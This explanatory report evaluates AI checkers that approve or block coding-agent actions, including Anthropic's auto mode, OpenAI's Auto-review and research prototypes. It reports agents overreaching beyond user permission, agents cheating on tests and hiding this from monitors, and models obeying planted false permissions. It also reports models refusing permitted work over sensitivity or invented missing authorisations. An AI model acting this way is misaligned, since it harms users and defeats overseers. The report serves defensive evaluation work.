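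Anthropic also compared different inputs for the classifier and chose the user's messages and the tool calls. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

This is reasonable but fairly weak evidence, because Anthropic gives no figures for the comparison and its test set for overreach has only 52 cases. Each case changes the miss rate by about two percentage points, so a small difference could easily be chance. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's own framing. Mythos 5's reasoning misled some monitors, which fits that explanation.

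Since then, Anthropic has given the classifier more facts that don't come from the agent's account. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself to check whether there is any, and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether a code upload is going to a public or private repository.

Some of this came from tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic says the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the classifier, mainly by adding context. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic reported no false-block rate for this test, so some of the gain could have come from blocking more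 actions overall, including harmless ones.

### The first results, and what 52 cases can show

Anthropic's March 2026 results show what each stage contributes:

| | Staff actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreach missed (of 52) | Synthetic leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the product usable. In a session with 200 checked actions, the first stage alone would wrongly stop about 17 of them, while both stages together would stop about one. But the second stage also clears some harmful actions that the first caught, so misses rose about two and a half times for overreach and three times for leaks.

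The 17% corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, which leaves a lot of room for chance. A standard way to measure this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With nine misses in 52 cases of overreach, the interval for the classifier's miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. For synthetic leaks, with 57 misses in 1,000, it is about 4% to 7%. The second estimate is more precise, but it comes from a less realistic test because the leaks are invented.

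The interval also reflects only chance variation. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also adjusted the first stage using the same set, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases. The true miss rate in March may therefore have been higher than 17%. The current rate could be lower, because Anthropic has since added rules and replaced the classifier's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Sonnet 5.

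In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

### Codex reviews requests to leave the sandbox

Codex runs the agent inside a sandbox, where it can act freely. When the agent wants to do something the sandbox forbids, such as connect to the internet or change a file outside it, it asks permission, and Auto-review decides in the user's place. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the proportions with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer approach four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

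The reviewer therefore never judges harm that stays inside the sandbox. A command that discards a day of unsaved work in the project folder may not cross any boundary. Auto mode would send that command to its classifier, which blocks it by default. The sandbox still stops uploads from any program without network access.

The reviewer also reads more than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, it usually gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. In the backup example, the reviewer could see the result of the lookup and confirm the address. But it could also read a planted note or the agent's excuses, which auto mode removes. The companies' results don't show which choice is better,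 because they used different models and tests.

A denial comes with a reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by other means. Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one retry of one exact action, but the reviewer checks that retry too and can deny it again.

Trębacz and colleagues report these results:

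| Test | Blocked |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overreach | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection: remote code, stolen secrets and uploads | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection: all attack categories | 90.2% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 96.1% |

The headline figure for prompt injection is 99.3%, but a footnote gives 90.2% when attacks that delete or tamper with data are included. Trębacz and colleagues write that the reviewer mostly allowed these attacks because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. Some of the apparent misses may therefore reflect doubtful labels, but the lower figure is still more relevant to a user who cares about deleted data. The MonitoringBench figure is also generous, because it counts a success if the reviewer would reject any action in the session, even if the damage came earlier.

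Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's own staff had approved. People approve nearly everything, so some of the other 0.9% were probably correct denials, and that figure is not quite a false-block rate. Auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic cases of overreach, while auto mode missed 17% of real ones. This doesn't show that Auto-review catches more overreach, because the two sets may not be equally hard, and even if they were, 9.7% is within auto mode's margin of error.

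OpenAI's own tests found cases where Auto-review could be misled into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect such a system ever to give firm guarantees. It also doesn't offer Auto-review as protection against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could write an innocent-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox. At release, Auto-review used GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning, although more powerful models did better in OpenAI's tests. Outside researchers have also got checkers to approve harmful code that a command fetched from elsewhere.

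### Should a checker read the agent's reasoning?

Neither company's checker reads the agent's private reasoning. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a monitor gains from reading it in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They asked nine models to carry out 52 harmful tasks on a computer, such as disabling its firewall, while four monitors built on Claude and GPT-4o models watched for malicious behaviour.

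The monitors detected 77% of the tasks on average when they were given the agent's reasoning, and about 65% when they were given only its actions. In one example, an agent copied the user's pictures into a folder named "upload". A monitor given only the commands classified this as ordinary file handling. When it was also given the reasoning, which mentioned moving the files "stealthily", it identified the copying as the first step of a theft.

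However, the two averages don't cover the same tasks. For the actions-only average, Tian and colleagues left out every task the agent had refused at once, because there were no actions to judge. Three of the agents (two Gemini models and Mistral Large 2) refused almost nothing, so their two sets of tasks are nearly identical. For those three, access to the agent's reasoning raised detection by only two or three points on average, and detection fell slightly for Mistral Large 2. The monitors that read the reasoning also received the user's instruction, which may have contributed to the gain.

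An agent's reasoning can also mislead the monitor. One agent overloaded a computer's processor and then shut the machine down. The monitor flagged the commands when it saw them alone, but classified them as a legitimate stress test when it also saw the agent's reasoning.

Summaries helped more where the researchers tried them. The monitor summarised each step, then combined the summaries into a report on the whole task. This improved detection by up to 13%. A pattern such as "collects files, hides them, opens a connection" is easier to see in a short report than in a long list of commands. A checker that must decide before each action can summarise only what has happened so far, so it might recognise the pattern late.

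These results come from older models and from users who openly asked for harm, which is a different problem from overreach. The tests included no harmless tasks, so they can't show whether reasoning or summaries made the monitors more accurate or just more likely to flag any task.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses research on coding agents that cheat on their tests. A model that read the agents' reasoning, even one weaker than the agent, caught much more of the cheating than a model that saw only their actions. But when training put heavy pressure on agents to avoid detection, they kept cheating while their reasoning looked innocent. That is a good argument for letting a harness block code when the agent's reasoning looks suspicious, but never approve code because the reasoning looks innocent.

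### Auto mode and people on the same commands

The experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands against auto mode's 89%, also shows how far the two judges' errors overlapped. Anthropic's counts give this table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

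Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. A careful developer working on their own project would probably add more, especially if they were asked about only a few important actions. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same in long sessions.

Still, auto mode allowed 11% of commands that Anthropic had chosen as clearly dangerous. That is a high miss rate for obvious cases, and it looks good mainly because humans do so much worse.

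Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm and for whether the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This result is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions for milder reasons, that alone would lower their share of serious harm.

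### What adding a checker changes

The best test of a checker is to run the same agent with and without it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to do this for prompt injection in July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money to a fraudster.

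| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a checker | With its checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Newer Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |

Auto-review mode stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that reduction may come from the sandbox rather than the reviewer, because the comparison was with Full Access mode, which also turns off the sandbox. OpenAI's higher figure of 99.3% covers only requests that reached the reviewer. Many of the attacks here went through a web browser, and some of those actions may not have needed approval.

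The table's results for Claude provide almost no evidence about the checker, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. An average of 0.09% over three models would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost no attacks left to stop.

Anthropic paid for the test and published it, but some details of the test may have favoured Codex. For example, Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older Claude model, which could have made them more effective against the newer Claude models. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test, so the 5.83% figure may no longer apply.

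Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, explain why attack success rates can hide a weak checker. If the agent ignores a planted instruction, the checker never has to judge the harmful action, so the test doesn't show whether the checker would have allowed it. They instead take an ordinary task, stop at each step and ask the checker about actions the agent never proposed, some necessary for the task and some not. They then add up the unnecessary actions the checker allows, weighting each by its possible harm, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible payment.

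When five defences, including auto mode, were tested this way, neither attack success nor completed tasks predicted the result. Two of the defences allowed almost the same amount of unnecessary access, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks was 37 percentage points higher with one than with the other. A checker can therefore block more ordinary work without preventing more unnecessary access.

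### Showing the checker what the code does

Auto mode's classifier can judge a script that the agent wrote because the script's text is in the transcript. It is much less able to judge a script that came with the project, because it receives only a line such as `make migrate`. If the agent read the file, the contents would be in a tool result, which the classifier doesn't receive.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, a different team from the one that surveyed developers about approvals, measured how much this matters. They also built an alternative called Caper, which works as follows:

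1. Caper saves a copy of the sandbox's current state.
2. It runs the proposed command in the sandbox with no network access and holds back the output.
3. It writes a short report of the effects, such as changed files, attempts to connect and passwords read.
4. A separate model reads the report along with the conversation, and decides whether the effects fit the user's request.
5. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

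The researchers used two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 ordinary development requests, each with a way to cause harm. The second has 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these 102 tasks has a harmless twin with the same request and command, so blocking the twin is always a mistake.

| Approval step | Harm on SABER | Harm from hidden code | Harmless twins blocked |
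|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the commands with hidden harm and the same share of their harmless versions, so it couldn't tell them apart. In one case, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`. Auto mode allowed the command, which also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and its approver blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

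These figures describe auto mode's design better than the product people use, because the agent ran on GLM-5.3-Flash and the classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Anthropic's models. The runs with no approval also used a different harness, so the gap between the first two rows doesn't isolate the effect of auto mode. The last two rows are a fair comparison because they used the same agent, harness and approving model.

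Wu and colleagues then varied what Caper's approver received on the tasks with hidden harm:

| What the approver received | Harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

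More conversation made the approver stricter, but no better at telling harmful code from harmless code. Asking the model to read the files and predict their effects prevented most of the harm, but the model still blocked most of the harmless twins. Using the observed effects was the only approach that both prevented the harm and let the harmless twins run.

Oddly, an approver shown the command's observed effects did better when it wasn't also shown the conversation. Perhaps the user's request made the command look more acceptable than it was. But ignoring the request was safe here only because the user never wanted the hidden damage. In everyday work, a user may well ask an agent to delete a file, and an approver that hasn't seen the request would have to guess whether the deletion was intended.

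The approver must also be capable enough to use good evidence. When a weaker model was the approver, showing it observed effects cut false blocks from 54% to 5%, but harm rose from 26% to 33%. OpenAI saw a clearer benefit in the related task of reviewing finished code changes. Giving the model it had trained for this task access to the whole repository and letting it run code improved both recall and precision.

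Wu and colleagues also tested a system that shows the agent what each command changed and lets the agent undo it. With this system, 35.3% of the hidden-code tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% with Caper. The agent undid nothing in 36 of the 102 tasks, and 33 of those ended in harm. Caper's approver was separate from the agent, used a different model, and decided before the changes took effect, so the test doesn't show how much each of these differences helped.

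Caper's approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the sandbox added roughly half a second for each allowed command. A larger limitation is that Caper can undo only what happens inside the sandbox. It can't first try out a message to a customer or a change to a live database, so the approver still has to judge those actions before seeing their effects.

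## Judging what the user has permitted

Caper can show a checker that a command deleted three branches of a project, but not whether the user wanted them deleted. That depends on what the user permitted, and people who ask an agent for help rarely state what it isn't allowed to do.

### A vague request taken as consent

Anthropic gives examples of misses in which auto mode's classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. The classifier could treat the request "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push, which the request doesn't mention. A PR (pull request) is a set of proposed changes to a shared project, and a force-push overwrites the history of the shared copy. The classifier could also treat one earlier approval of a similar action as approval for the next.

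In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project and can exist both on the user's computer and on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

A checker can easily establish that this command deletes branches and that the user asked for some kind of clean-up. If it checks only those two facts, it will approve the command, even though the user didn't mention the server or say whose branches to delete. Anthropic thinks auto mode should block the command because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to undo and the user may have meant only the local branches.

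The classifier's instructions already require it to treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unpermitted until the user says otherwise, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. The misses happened despite these instructions. Anthropic tried rewording them but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### A test built from vague requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests like this one. Its test set, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a shared cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The requests vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its targets and how much damage a mistake could do. Each request has a reference answer that lists the targets the agent may touch, and an action that affects anything else is out of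 scope.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the requests led to 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus compared each action with the reference answer. A person who independently labelled 50 of the actions agreed with Claude Opus on 44.

| Actions | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Actions the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
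| File edits, which skip the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The headline miss rate of 81% reflects both a gap in auto mode's review and the way the test was set up. Auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project folder, and in this test that folder held files that represented real jobs, services and stored data. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the file instead. Some real projects control live systems through files like these, but the test probably makes the gap look larger than it is in ordinary coding.

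The 70.3% miss rate is a better measure of the classifier's judgement. The classifier blocked 30% of the out-of-scope actions it judged and 32% of the permitted ones, so it could not tell them apart on these requests. Higher stakes mainly made auto mode stricter. For requests that involved high-impact systems, its miss rate was 74.7% instead of 88.1%, but its false-block rate was 34.8% instead of 9.2%.

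In branch clean-up tasks, the classifier allowed 17 of 22 out-of-scope actions. Ji and colleagues observed that it rarely blocked commands that deleted one precisely named branch, but more often blocked those that deleted several at once. They suggest that it reacts to the size of an operation instead of checking whether the user permitted each target. The results for branch commands fit this explanation, but the evidence across all tasks is weaker because the mix of tasks also changed with the size of the operations.

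Ji and colleagues also warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which came from overreach in real work, whereas AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets next to each other.

### Limits that nobody stated

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (Yang and colleagues) tested newer versions of three products on the same 128 requests. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). The checkers also blocked 37%, 31% and 10% of permitted actions, respectively. These rates can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged only the actions its own agent proposed. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

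The researchers then looked for the rule that each out-of-scope action had broken. For 132 of the 143 actions, that rule appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool output. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose. The reference answer permitted deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the checker approved.

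Ji and colleagues say their reference answers mechanically apply the limits in each request. That is hard to reconcile with the 32 requests with the broadest wording. For example, the broad wording is "the stale jobs" and a narrower version is "my stale jobs", but the reference answer permits the same jobs for both.

Yang and colleagues next added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the recorded actions without running them. One rule, for example, permitted deleting only files in the development area that belonged to a user called Alex and to the "auth" component. The rules set conditions but didn't list the permitted targets, so the checkers still had to apply them. The actions were the same in both rounds:

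| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, rules added | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The range for Codex covers two runs. The figures for the original requests differ from the earlier ones because the checkers judged the actions afresh. Across three rounds with the original requests, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.)

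Both kinds of error fell at once, so the checkers had become better at telling the two kinds of action apart, not just stricter.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) found a similar effect with written policies. The study gave 23 models rules about risky actions, first as one-sentence definitions and then with examples of what each rule did and didn't cover. The examples raised detection for all 23 and reduced false alarms for 21. One model's detection rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno explains the gain the same way, saying the longer rules stated boundaries that the labels had relied on but the short definitions had left out. Beno works for a company that makes such a checker, and language models wrote and labelled the test actions.

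### What the high miss rate measures

Much of the 54% to 93% therefore comes from unstated limits rather than poor judgement. A checker can't enforce a rule about ownership if the user hasn't given one and nothing else in its input implies one.

This doesn't fully excuse the checkers. Most people would hesitate before deleting a colleague's files, even if nobody had told them not to. Anthropic also instructs its classifier to treat such gaps as a lack of permission. A good judge should detect when it has too little information to decide, and should not guess.

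But refusing also blocks the clean-up that the user did want, because the same vague request covers it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) shows that a task's text can reveal little about whether an action is authorized. It uses pairs of tasks in which an action is authorized in one and unauthorized in the other. Most of the pairs have identical text, so a checker that reads only the text and always gives the same answer to the same input could get both tasks right in at most 1.41% of pairs, while random guessing could reach about 26%.

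People also find these cases difficult. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three annotators judged whether 106 possible changes in simulated office tasks were authorized, and they answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings. A miss rate on vague requests therefore depends partly on how the researchers settled cases that people would dispute.

Asking the user is often useful when a case is doubtful. Yang and colleagues recommend this but did not measure how often a checker would need to ask.

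### Stated limits also change what the agent proposes

Vague requests make an agent much more likely to propose an out-of-scope action, which a checker may then miss. In Yang and colleagues' original runs, the agents almost never proposed such an action when the request named its target. With the broadest wording, Claude Code and Qwen Code each did so in 31% of requests and Codex in 75%.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in a larger test of 2,208 versions of 69 tasks. When the agents acted, they touched a wrong target or did more than necessary in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Unclear targets caused most of the wrong choices. Warning signs that a mistake could do widespread damage barely reduced the agents' willingness to act.

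Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks in each product with the rules added, and none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Under the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended exactly as they should rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code reached only 49%, partly because its repeated attempts to write notes to a memory file were denied.

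However, the researchers took the rules from the reference answers, so the rules were complete. A user writing from memory would forget some. Yang and colleagues cite another study that clarified only which environment the user meant. Agents in that study still chose wrong targets in 40% to 49% of the runs in which they changed anything.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Overeager Coding Agents* that Claude Code's rate of overreach rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when they removed an explicit statement of what the user permitted and changed nothing else. They argue that an agent with a written list of limits is matching text and doesn't have to work out the boundary itself. The zero in 384 runs therefore shows that agents can follow clear limits, but it is weak evidence of how they behave with the requests people normally write.

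Writing the rules may take less work than it sounds. Yang and colleagues needed only eight for all 128 tasks, because one rule covered every request for the same kind of work in the same environment. A team could keep such rules in a settings file instead of repeating them in every request.

### The mistakes that remained

With the rules stated, the three checkers still missed 26 of the 143 actions, counting the first of the two Codex runs. Six of these misses happened because the checker didn't receive the facts it needed to apply the rule. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's identifier, while the job's owner appears in the output of an earlier search. The checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't read such outputs.

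Yang and colleagues measured the effect of this by giving the recorded actions to nine models under one common procedure. The table shows the share of out-of-scope actions that the models missed:

| What the models received | Original request | Rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| Also the tool outputs | 62% | 2% |
| Also the current owner and status of each target | 59% | 1% |

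Tool outputs did not lower the overall miss rate until the models also had the rules. A tool output may show that a file belongs to a colleague, but deleting it is wrong only if the user limited the task to their own files. The rules alone did not always help either. For job cancellations, the miss rate was 55% with the original requests and 60% with the rules, but it fell to 4% when the models also received the tool outputs.

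This makes Anthropic's decision to withhold tool outputs look more harmful than it did when the rules were also missing. But withholding them also protects the checker from planted instructions, which these tests didn't include. A harness could perhaps look up each target's owner and pass only that fact to the checker, much as Claude Code does with unsaved work. Yang and colleagues added those facts only when the checker also had the full outputs, so their results don't show how well this would work.

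Another seven misses happened because the checker considered the damage small or reversible. Codex's checker rates how clearly the user authorized an action and, separately, how risky it is. In its second run with the rules, it rated authorization as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 of those it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. For 15 of those 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible.

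This is partly what OpenAI asked for. Trębacz and colleagues describe Auto-review as a way to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, so it can allow a minor action that the user didn't clearly authorize. But in these cases the user had set an explicit limit and the checker had detected it. A vendor therefore has to decide whether low risk can ever override such a limit, and users should know what it decided.

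Three more misses involved commands that changed nothing. The other ten can't be explained, because the records of that Codex run lacked the checker's full reasoning.

### Whether a stronger checker helps

Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models did better in OpenAI's tests, both at detecting risk and at working out what the user intended, but they give no figures. Yang and colleagues also tested stronger models, sending the recorded requests to one from each vendor, and found no consistent gain. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.6 Luna, the Codex checker's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84. With a stronger model, Qwen Code's misses rose from 25 to 26 of 35.

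Replacing Claude Sonnet 5 with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's checker did not improve its judgment of permission. Misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but Opus 5.5 had refused to answer every one of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict. On 224 permitted actions from another set of tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

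Both findings can be true because the tests require different things. OpenAI's test of overreach covers unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. The action often contains evidence of these dangers, and a stronger model can notice more of it or interpret the user's words more carefully. In AmPermBench, the deciding rule was usually missing from everything the checker received. A stronger model has no advantage in those cases, just as it couldn't tell who owned the storage account from the two-line upload script.

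Yang and colleagues tried these replacements only on the original requests, so they didn't test whether a stronger model in the same product would apply stated rules better. Models still differed when the rules were stated. Under the common procedure, GPT-5.6 Luna blocked 38% of permitted actions with the rules and 37% without them.

### When a block is a failed review

Claude Opus 5.5's refusals show that a checker can have a low miss rate without judging anything. Jing and colleagues designed their test set, AuthorizationPairs, to expose this. Each of its 50 scenarios puts one operation in four situations. The operation is lawful in two and forbidden in two, depending only on the evidence of permission. For example, a refund is lawful while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. A checker that approves everything or blocks everything therefore gets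 half the answers wrong.

Three security experts labelled the situations and agreed unanimously on 186 of 200, far more than the annotators of the office tasks did, probably because the policy and the evidence were written out in full. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, both small enough for a company to run itself, answered all 160 test questions correctly. Their perfect scores fit Yang and colleagues' finding that missing information causes many of the errors.

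When asked to set out its requirements, findings and evidence along with its decision, Qwen3.5-9B often gave answers that the program around it couldn't read. In three runs, 117 to 124 of the 160 answers contained no usable decision, and each of these blocked the operation. For Qwen3.5-27B with extended reasoning turned off, the figure was 48 to 50.

A count of prevented harm would not show this. In another run, Qwen3.5-9B let none of the 80 forbidden operations through, but it correctly denied only 22 of them. The other 58 stopped because its answers were unreadable. It also completed only 10 of the 80 lawful operations. When the researchers forced its answers into a fixed format, it still let no forbidden operation through and completed 71 lawful ones.

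In later runs with the fixed format, the same model still misjudged some operations, allowing up to six forbidden ones. A vendor therefore needs to record whether each block came from a readable denial, because unreadable answers and wrong answers need different fixes.

### What a second reviewer adds

Adding a second checker and running an action only if both approve never adds a wrong approval, but any permitted action that the first checker blocked stays blocked, and the second may block other permitted actions.

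Jing and colleagues measured the trade on 1,215 further requests, which they took from public examples for two access-control systems. The systems themselves supplied the correct answers, so there was little room for dispute. The researchers combined the models' recorded decisions in different ways:

| Reviewers | Wrong approvals (of 448 forbidden) | Right approvals (of 767 lawful) |
|---|---|---|
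| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Adding the 27B model to the 9B model was clearly worthwhile, because it removed 260 wrong approvals and only eight right ones. Adding Safeguard to the 27B model removed one wrong approval but rejected 171 lawful requests. In one case, Safeguard mistakenly denied an employee access to an expense claim she had submitted herself, because it missed an indirect rule that gave her access.

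A second reviewer is therefore most useful when the first one approves too much and the second knows the rules well. If forbidden requests are rare, as they are in ordinary coding, most of what a strict second reviewer blocks will be legitimate work. But one wrong approval could let the agent delete a production database, and a company might accept 171 extra blocks to prevent that.

These were single decisions with the policy written out, whereas in a long coding session the user's permission may be scattered over many messages.

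### When the agent decides for itself

Some systems have no separate checker for most actions, so the acting agent has to decide whether a request gives it permission to act. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models handle this in a simulated consulting firm. In each of 135 pairs of cases, the user's request and any documents are identical, but one fact about permission differs, so the agent should act in one case and refuse in the other.

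In one pair, a user asks the agent to read a memo and carry out its action items, which include sending a list of a client's contacts to a named employee. In one version, the system has verified that a colleague wrote the memo, while in the other, the author is an outsider whose identity the system couldn't verify.

A model passes a pair only if it gets both versions right. The researchers first gave the models no information about authors or permissions, as in the four agent systems they examined. The two versions then looked the same, so the models passed only 5.8% of pairs, by luck, and carried out both versions in 55%.

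The researchers then labelled each document with its verified author and listed what the requester was allowed to do. The models refused 86% of forbidden requests, up from 40%, and passed 49% of pairs. But they still failed to carry out about 37% of permitted requests, much as before. Automatically blocking every forbidden action would have raised the pass rate only to 63%, because a block can't make an agent carry out a permitted request it has declined.

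Siu and colleagues examined 500 of the failures on permitted requests. In 22%, the model refused because the material was sensitive, with explanations such as "this is HR data", although the user had permission to use it. In 12%, it claimed that an authorization was missing, although the system had not reported this. Some failures occurred because the test limited each run to five turns. Excluding the runs that hit this limit raises the completion rate for permitted requests from about 63% to 67%.

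The models erred in different directions. GPT-5.4 and three others refused at least 98% of forbidden requests when they had the permission information, but completed only 33% to 61% of permitted ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of permitted requests and refused only 32% of forbidden ones. The models are from the first half of 2026 and the tasks were office work, so current coding agents may do better.

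Some of the refusals may also be more sensible than their scores suggest. The correct answers assume that a verified colleague may give the agent tasks through a document. A cautious employee who read a memo asking for a client's contact list might well check with someone before sending it, but the scoring counts checking as a failure.

The source of permission information matters as much as its content. When Siu and colleagues put a false author label or a false grant of permission inside a document, the models followed it in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false grants, although it had been told that only the system's own author labels were valid. A harness that blocks any action missing from its own list of permissions would stop the falsely permitted actions, regardless of the document's content.
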